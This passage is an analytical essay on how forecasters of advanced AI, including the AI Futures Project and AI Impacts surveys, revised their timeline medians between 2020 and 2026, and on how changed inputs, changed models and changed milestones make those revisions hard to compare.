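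Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before becoming more doubtful about their implications. He argued that more computing power for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also speed up research by running more experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, twice the experiment compute that the earlier trend predicted would make research 1.37 times as fast without any help from AI. If something like this happened, AI's contribution is smaller than 1.7x, and the feedback from better AI to faster research is weaker than the group's forecast assumes.

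Tadepalli also objected to the forecast for TED-AI. METR studied progress toward automating AI research, but many people with later timelines expect the bottleneck to come afterwards, when AI must learn from data in other fields. They can accept METR's findings and expect an SAR sooner without changing their estimate of the time from an SAR to TED-AI. Zvi thought an SAR in 2027 was slightly less likely than not. He also argued that forecasters should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report.

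## Changed numbers, changed structures and changed milestones

Between 2020 and 2026, forecasters moved their medians by putting new numbers into a model, rewriting the model, or forecasting a different milestone. Many revisions combine two of these. The table compares the main revisions and, where someone has divided the shift among its inputs, gives the years attributed to each in parentheses.

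| Revision | Milestone | Old and new date | Main inputs | Kind of change | Source of the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 to 2022 | TAI | About 2050 to about 2040 | Lower requirement, cheaper computing (about 2 to 4) | Parameter and structural | Calculated from her inputs |
| Davidson's model compared with Cotra's, 2023 | TAI, then full automation of cognitive work | 2053 to 2043 | Help from AI (6), trade-off between training and running (5), training budgets (2) | Structural, parameter and milestone | Davidson |
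| Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, 2025 | Full automation of cognitive work | 2040 to late 2028 | Lower requirement (7), faster growth (5) | Parameter | Calculated from Crox's runs |
| Corrections to the AI 2027 model, 2025 | SC | August 2027 to November 2029 | Diminishing returns (1.1), interpolation error (0.8) | Mostly structural | Lifland and Kokotajlo |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | SC | January 2027 to December 2031 | Less help from AI (2), experiment compute (1), slower growth in compute and staff (1), other estimates (1) | Structural and parameter | AI Futures Project |
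| Greenblatt, 2025 | Full automation of AI research | About January 2032 to about January 2034 | Slower growth in time horizons | Parameter | None |
| Kokotajlo, 2025 | TED-AI | 2027 to about 2030 | More work left after RE-Bench, slower growth | Parameter | None |
| Lifland, 2025 | TED-AI | 2031 to 2035 | Corrected model, then a new model (most of the 4) | Mostly structural | Estimated from his stated reasons |
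| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AC | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Faster doublings (most of the 1.5), lower requirement | Parameter | Calculated from his inputs |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Uplift and revenue anchors | Structural, perhaps also milestone | None |
| Lifland, November 2026 | SAR | About 2030 to 2027 | Faster progress at Anthropic | Parameter | None |

Only one row has two milestones, but someone who read only the announcements' headlines would have mixed milestones more often. The AI Futures Project's main milestone was the superhuman coder (SC) in April 2025, the automated coder (AC) in December 2025 and the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in November 2026. The group told a reader that it switched to the AC because that milestone seemed more appropriate.

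Kokotajlo's last two forecasts show how such a switch can hide a revision. In August 2026, his median for an SAR was about the end of 2028. In November, he forecast one in 2027, so his median had moved earlier by about a year or more. The change is easy to miss because his August median for an AC, an easier milestone, was also in 2027.

### Converting one milestone into another

To compare dates for two milestones, a reader needs an estimate of the time between them:

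old date for the new milestone = old date for the old milestone + lag

In April 2025, Lifland's median for an SC was 2030, and he added a year to get 2031 for TED-AI. By January 2026, his TED-AI median was January 2035. If "2030" means the middle of that year, the new TED-AI date is four and a half years after the old SC date. One of those years is the lag between the two milestones, so his TED-AI median moved by three and a half years.

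The forecasters' other published dates imply these lags:

| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | SC, 2030 | TED-AI, 2031 | 1 year |
| Lifland, around January 2026 | AC, mid-2032 | TED-AI, January 2035 | 2.5 years |
| Kokotajlo, around January 2026 | AC, late 2029 | TED-AI, December 2030 | about 1 year |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC, November 2027 | SAR, about the end of 2028 | about 1 year |

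Lifland's lag more than doubles between the first two rows, partly because an AC is easier to build than an SC and so comes earlier. The lag also depends on the forecaster. Adding Lifland's 2.5 years to Kokotajlo's AC date would put Kokotajlo's TED-AI median in mid-2032, a year and a half later than his actual one. Applying a forecaster's newest lag to both his old and new dates can also mislead, because it would hide any change in how fast he expects AI to improve after the first milestone, and that change is part of the revision.

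Adding even the right median lag to the median wait for an AC only approximates the median wait for TED-AI. Suppose five equally likely scenarios have waits of 2, 4, 6, 10 and 30 years for an AC, and lags of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 10 years from there to TED-AI. If the waits and lags are paired in that order, the median wait for TED-AI is 8 years, the sum of the two medians. If the lags are paired in reverse order, the totals are 12, 8, 8, 11 and 30.5 years, and the median is 11.

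In the AI Futures Model, an early AC usually goes with a fast takeoff, so adding medians works fairly well. Kokotajlo doubted this link in the AI Futures Project's December announcement. He thought that if an AC arrives late, companies may have built up so much computing power that takeoff is extremely fast.

Older forecasts often have no lag to use. The AI Futures Project published a graph of Kokotajlo's AGI medians since 2018, but his statements were about several different events. In early 2020 he gave a 40% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, which the group read as a median of roughly 2050. That November he gave a 50% chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030. Zvi defines that as the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. It could come before or after AGI, so the apparent 20-year drop within 2020 is between dates for two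 different milestones. His next date, from August 2021, was an AI timelines median of 2029, so most of the drop was probably real. The 2023 entry is for another milestone, AI that can automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

Lifland was not certain which milestone Kokotajlo's 2027 median had referred to when they started writing the AI 2027 scenario. He told AXRP that it was AGI, or maybe superintelligence, and then that the superintelligence median might have been 2030.

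### The same survey, decades apart

The wording of a milestone has a much larger effect in surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that has run such surveys since 2016, asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

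Both questions are about what is possible. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI, yet the survey put it 69 years later.

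The 69-year gap reflects how differently people answer two questions about nearly the same thing, so it can't be used to estimate how long AI would take to get from one stage to another. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the latest survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though the definitions and the way the questions were asked may each explain part of it.

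AI Impacts published the latest edition in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The size of the revision also depends on the question, so accurate reports can give very different figures for the change in researchers' timelines. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 12 or 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier. In the next survey, the two dates shifted by 5 and 18 years, respectively.

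Portfolio describes the long-run change as a fall in the wait for HLMI from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only 19 years earlier. The participants also change between editions. For the latest one, AI Impacts invited people who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023, and about 10% replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such journals and conferences. The answers are from 2024, so the 2042 date leaves out everything researchers learned in 2025 and 2026. Comparing it with Lifland's November 2026 forecast would mix different people, milestones and years.

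Secondary accounts add confusion by changing the definition of HLMI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is far less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so a reader would think researchers expected much less by 2047 than they did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. The median in that group's survey was 2030. The narrower definition and the choice of participants may each explain some of the difference from 2042.

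The form of the question affects forecasts even when the milestone stays the same. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which AI has a given probability of reaching a milestone, and others for the probability that AI reaches it by a given year. The AI Futures Project cites the large difference between the answers as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about when AGI will arrive.

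### The newspaper stories of January 2026

After the AI Futures Project released its new model, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of the Guardian's story, reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034.

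Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had slipped to 2028 before the scenario came out, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* stated at the time. The team kept the 2027 date partly because it was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland later told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting.

The new dates came from the model's website, which still used Lifland's parameters, and his dates were later than Kokotajlo's. The newspapers therefore compared Kokotajlo's most likely year with the result of a single run that used Lifland's inputs.

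Kokotajlo's own AGI median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 (as of April 2025) to December 2030. A reader of the announcement described the shift for coding as 2027 to 2031. A member of the AI Futures Project, presumably Kokotajlo, replied that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029 and that he and Lifland disagreed on some things.

The AI Futures Project named the Guardian, the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post in its correction. The Post had also compared the old most likely year with new medians, though the medians it used were Kokotajlo's own, from a tweet. The group also objected that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027. It added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. Members of the group told a reader that they had written to every publication,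 and that the only one to reply denied making any mistake.

The group accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. According to Antena 3's retelling, the Guardian reported that 2027 was a "most likely" date and that others on the team expected later ones. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that their timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published. A careful reader could have noticed that the comparison was wrong but couldn't have worked out the right one from the article.

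The direction of a revision can depend on which summary is compared. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved seven months earlier, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's update noticed that his most likely year had moved later, from 2027 to 2028. His probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 had also fallen, from 25% to 23%.

### Lifland's belief and his model

The newspapers also treated the model's output as what the forecasters believed, but Lifland's own forecast and the model's output moved by different amounts. The table combines his published dates with a few conversions, which are explained below it.

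| Lifland's medians | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC, model | August 2027 | about August 2032 | 5 |
| SC, belief | 2030 | between spring 2033 and early 2034 | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| TED-AI, model | August 2028 or December 2029 | mid-2036 | 6.5 to 8 |
| TED-AI, belief | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 |

Lifland's new median of mid-2032 was for the AC, so comparing it with his old SC date, two years earlier, understates how far he moved. In his model, the SC median is about 1.7 years after the AC median, which would put his SC median in early 2034. But he also thought the model's takeoff was too slow, and expected 2.5 years from an AC to TED-AI, less than half of the model's lag. If he would shorten the time from an AC to an SC in the same proportion, his SC median would be spring 2033.

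The old model's TED-AI dates are the SC medians of its two variants plus his one-year lag. The new model's TED-AI date is his adjusted forecast plus the year and a half he had subtracted from the model's own.

His belief moved less mainly because he had never fully trusted the April model. He had put his SC median well after both variants' dates in case the model was flawed or incomplete. He had therefore already allowed for some of the errors that critics later found, which had made the model too optimistic. In December he wrote that his old median of 2030 looked more accurate than the model's December 2028.

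His adjustment for TED-AI also changed direction. In April it made his date 1.5 to 3 years later than the model's, and by January it made his date 1.5 years earlier. This change offset 3 to 4.5 years of the model's shift.

Kokotajlo followed the new model more closely. He sensed intuitively that an AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he thought his intuitions were probably wrong and wrote that he was "mostly just going with what the model says". He kept the model's median and widened the distribution on both sides. A correction to a model thus moves a forecaster's belief less when the forecaster had already expected more of the error.

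### Progress as fast as is technically feasible

Before August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had never made clear whether they were predicting when AI would actually reach a milestone or when it would do so if nobody slowed it down. Their documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had explicitly assumed that there would be none. In August 2026, they made every forecast from then on conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible.

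Adding this condition can move a median earlier even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability s to a slowdown long enough to rule out an AC for many years, and thinks it equally likely however fast AI is improving. The unconditional median is then the date by which

conditional probability = 0.5 ÷ (1 − s)

Halstead's August forecast gives a 50% chance of an AC by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the chance of a long slowdown is 10%, the unconditional median is the date by which he gives about 56%, which is around July 2029 if his probability rises evenly between the published dates. If the chance is 20%, the median is the date by which he gives 62.5%, around August 2030. Assuming no long slowdown would therefore move the median about 7 months earlier in the first case and about 19 months earlier in the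 second.

Those shifts are as large as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's revisions that month. Some or all of either forecaster's revision could be a milestone change, but only if he had previously allowed for a slowdown. The group didn't say which members had done so, and nobody published the probability of a slowdown that would be needed to convert the old dates.

Comparisons between forecasters have the same problem. The April 2025 model assumed no deliberate slowdown, but FutureSearch's final dates allowed for government intervention. Cotra's forecasts leave out regulation that might halt research, and the 2023 survey asked researchers to assume that science would continue without disruption. These conditions are similar but not identical. For example, a company that can't raise enough money for a larger training run isn't slowing down deliberately, but it isn't going as fast as is technically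 feasible.

The November forecast was conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of frontier AI, ideally followed by an international agreement. If companies do so, an SAR arriving long after 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

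## Whether the stated reasons explain the revisions

Attributing a revision to its inputs assumes that the forecaster changed the inputs first and the date followed. She might instead come to feel that AI is closer, move her date, and then look for inputs that produce it. Rerunning the model would attribute the same share of the revision to each input in both cases, but in the second, those shares would describe how she justified the new date, not why she moved it.

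### The date in AI 2027

The date in the AI 2027 scenario is older than the timelines model published with it. Kokotajlo later explained that the team set AGI in 2027 because that was his median when they began writing in early 2024. Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo based this median partly on his view that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps. Kokotajlo thought that companies had done little training on such tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also thought the trend on every benchmark he knew of would reach the top score by the end of 2027. METR had not yet published the time horizons that one of the model's two variants starts from.

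Lifland described the timelines forecast as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that more than a few of those involved had based their beliefs on the curve-fitting. Kokotajlo found this somewhat accurate but thought it understated the modelling's role. He said a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps argument had helped set his 2027 median, and that later modelling and new evidence had moved it to 2028. He also said the team would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible, so the model could have changed the date even though the date didn't come from it.

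### Reasons that forecasters forget

Lifland's earlier medians, which the AI Futures Project listed with his explanations in January 2026, show how incomplete stated reasons can be. The first two medians are forecasts for TAI.

| Date of forecast | Median | Lifland's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Assumed that people in AI are biased toward early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
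| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten, but probably fast progress such as GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten, but partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the published model |

His median moved 29 years earlier in total, and 15 of those years come from the two revisions whose reasons he has largely forgotten. The two revisions he attributes to a model add up to four years, and some of those are due to the RE-Bench scores.

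### Social pressure and incentives

In 2022 Cotra described pressures on her forecast in both directions. A large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, so she had an incentive to revise too little. But most of her social circle already expected TAI soon, which also helped to justify their choice of career. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, although she thought almost everyone outside that circle would call them too early. She admitted that she was less curious about the outsiders' objections than she perhaps should have been.

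None of this is among her seven reasons for earlier dates. She attributed the threefold rise in her odds of TAI by 2036 to what she had observed and worked out since 2020. Nobody can measure how much social pressure contributed, but even a modest effect would matter. If it had multiplied her odds by 1.5, everything else would have raised her probability from 15% to only 26%, and social pressure would account for nearly half of the rise to 35%.

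Institutions may add pressures of their own. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025) claimed that Open Philanthropy had used invalid reasoning to reach its timelines and then let them control its funding. A critic in the replies said that all the prize money in the organization's contest for challenges to its views went to arguments for later dates and lower risk. A defender answered that many of the staff had medians less than 30 years away, and that most AI safety grants seemed to be aimed at scenarios with early dates and high risk. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, who took early dates seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared that saying so would encourage others to get involved in AI.

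A forecast can also be much older than its publication date. An engineer on Davidson's takeoff model confirmed in the same discussion that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The report was nearly final well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but it was published two months after ChatGPT's release. Someone who looked only at the dates could easily think ChatGPT had influenced a forecast that was made before it came out.

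### Getting 2030 or 2050 from the same framework

Kokotajlo once changed each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he considered more accurate and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if biological anchors can produce 2030 as easily as 2050, he might as well admit that he starts with the intuition and chooses the parameters afterwards. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but saw nothing wrong with using a model to express and refine them, as long as doing so sometimes changes them too.

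Cotra's 2020 framework allows a median of either 2030 or 2050. Effective compute in the framework grows by about 6.7 OOM between those years, so moving the median from 2050 to 2030 requires input changes that add up to that much. Cutting the effective horizon length from nine hours to one second lowers the compute requirement by 4.5 OOM, and making the AI model a tenth of the size lowers it by another 1.8. Cotra's later correction to computing prices contributes about one OOM more, bringing the total to 7.3.

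This flexibility means that the date is only as good as the evidence for the inputs, but it doesn't prove that Kokotajlo worked backwards from a date. Some inputs are easier to check than others. In Crox's rerun of Davidson's model, for example, the growth rates came from measurements, but the lower requirement, which accounts for more than half of the revision, rested on his own judgement.

### When a model surprised its author

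A model is more likely to have changed a forecaster's mind if its result surprised them. In December 2024, Lifland moved his median earlier, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than he had expected. A year later, Kokotajlo moved toward the AI Futures Model's later dates even though they clashed with his intuition. People who build models only to support early dates are unlikely to publish one that delays their main milestone by five years.

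However, the published record shows only a small effect on Kokotajlo's own median. The AI Futures Project plots his AGI date as mid-2030 in November 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026, a difference of about five months. He may have taken early results into account before November, as Lifland did.

The group also tried to choose its inputs without looking at the results. In August 2026 it named one exception, Lifland, who had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. The exception matters because the group gave the uplift method the most weight. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views.

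Hiding the output is only a partial safeguard, because forecasters know that a shorter doubling time gives an earlier date even without running the model. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters without doing the calculation in his head. That makes it unlikely that he aimed for a particular month, but he could still have leaned toward early or late dates.

### How independent the three methods are

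In August 2026 Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they are likely to be wrong in the same way. If n methods each have a standard error of σ years, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then

standard error of the average = σ × √[(1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n]

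The table uses three methods, each with a standard error of two years. The last column gives the standard deviation of the difference between any two of their estimates.

| Correlation of errors | Standard error of the average | Equivalent number of independent methods | Spread between two methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 years | 3 | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 years | 1.5 | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.9 years | 1.2 | 1.3 years |

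With a correlation of 0.8, the methods will usually agree closely even when all of them are wrong, and three methods provide little more evidence than one.

The three methods are probably highly correlated, because they share most of the AI Futures Model and one person guessed the parameters for all of them. Lifland used the same methods with his own parameters and adjustments and got a median 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, so the choice of forecaster mattered more than the choice of method.

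Kokotajlo's comparison of real progress with the AI 2027 scenario is a useful fourth test, because events could have departed completely from the scenario. But the scenario's date comes from his own median in early 2024, so its agreement with his later forecasts is not fully independent evidence.

Forecasters also influence each other. Greenblatt and Lifland, for example, influenced Kokotajlo's choice of doubling time for uplift. If all three revise in the same direction, that is weaker evidence than if they had done so independently.

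### Why a revision should not be predictable

If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next month, she should raise it now. Her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which uses the property to test AI agents, describes it as the inability to predict the direction of one's next update. Strictly, only the average expected change must be zero, so a forecaster can assign a 70% chance to a three-point rise if she assigns the other 30% to a seven-point fall.

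The rule applies to the probability that AI reaches a milestone by a fixed date, not to medians. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses this kind of probability, the share of a forecast that lies below a threshold, to check whether a forecasting model is sound. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an Automated Coder (AC) arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance to one arriving in 2040, and will soon learn which is right. Her median is 2028 and can only stay there or move to 2040. Her probability of an AC by 2030 is 60%, and it has a 60% chance of becoming 100% and a 40% chance of becoming 0%, which averages to 60%.

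Kokotajlo appeared to break the rule in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement. He wrote that private information pushed him toward somewhat earlier dates "in expectation" and that he expected to revise that way within about three months, but he kept the model's median. If he expected his probability of an AC by some fixed date to rise on average, he should have raised it immediately.

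His statement is consistent with the rule if he was predicting only his median, or if his published forecast left out some of his private beliefs. In April he did move his AC median about 18 months earlier. If the private information contributed to that revision, the group's published reasons for it are incomplete.

On AXRP, Lifland gave a simpler example of a predictable revision. He reported the dates from the group's last official update but said his actual timelines might be a bit shorter because of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code's revenue. He gave his AGI median as 2035, but "maybe 2034 soon". A published median can lag behind a forecaster's beliefs just because the forecaster updates it only every few months.

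Cotra's revision doesn't break the rule. A consistent forecaster who starts at 15% can have up to a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35) of ever reaching 35%, so such a rise is not especially surprising. But in 2020 she should also have thought her probability might fall, since deep learning could have stopped improving with scale over the next two years. For example, a one-in-three chance of rising to 35% would balance a two-in-three chance of falling to 5%.

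However, several of Cotra's main reasons, such as the lower bar for TAI, came from further thought rather than new events. The rule assumes a forecaster who has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, which no real person has done. It still applies to errors she can foresee. Yudkowsky preferred to say that nobody knew the date, but he accepted that anyone who calls a forecast predictably wrong can fairly be asked in which direction, and he answered that Cotra's dates were too late.

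### What a run of revisions shows

Kokotajlo's published dates moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times in 2026. The direction changed only twice in these 11 revisions. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, the chance of two or fewer changes of direction would be 5%. Excluding the November 2025 revision, which may not have been a real change, raises that chance to 9%.

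This pattern could mean that he revised too little each time and had to catch up later, but the evidence for that is weak. The dates are for several milestones, and medians can move predictably even when a forecaster is consistent. The new information he was responding to may also have pointed in one direction for a while.

A single shared surprise can lead many forecasters to revise in the same direction. One participant in the discussion of Open Philanthropy recalled that in 2022 superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Cotra's report had already predicted $1 billion runs by 2025. Anyone whose forecast depended on such low spending would have had to revise it the same way.

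Augenblick and Rabin devised a better test, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) applies. For a forecaster who updates correctly, with p the probability of an event,

expected sum of squared changes in p = expected fall in p × (1 − p)

The right-hand side measures how much uncertainty the forecaster has resolved. At 15%, p × (1 − p) is 0.1275, so Cotra should have expected her squared changes to add up to that amount by the time the question was settled. Her rise to 35% added 0.04, about a third of the total. The same rise in two steps of 10 points would have added only 0.02, so revising too slowly tends to produce too little movement.

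Swings back and forth produce more movement than reduction in uncertainty. If a probability goes from 40% to 60% and back, the squared changes add up to 0.08, but the forecaster is as uncertain as before. Wiblin (2026) describes a swing like this in 2025, when many people moved their dates earlier after o1 and o3, then moved them later than where they had started. One such swing can be a reasonable response to evidence that pointed first one way and then the other. To distinguish reasonable swings from overreaction, the test needs many series of probabilities for fixed dates, and most timeline forecasters have published only a few.
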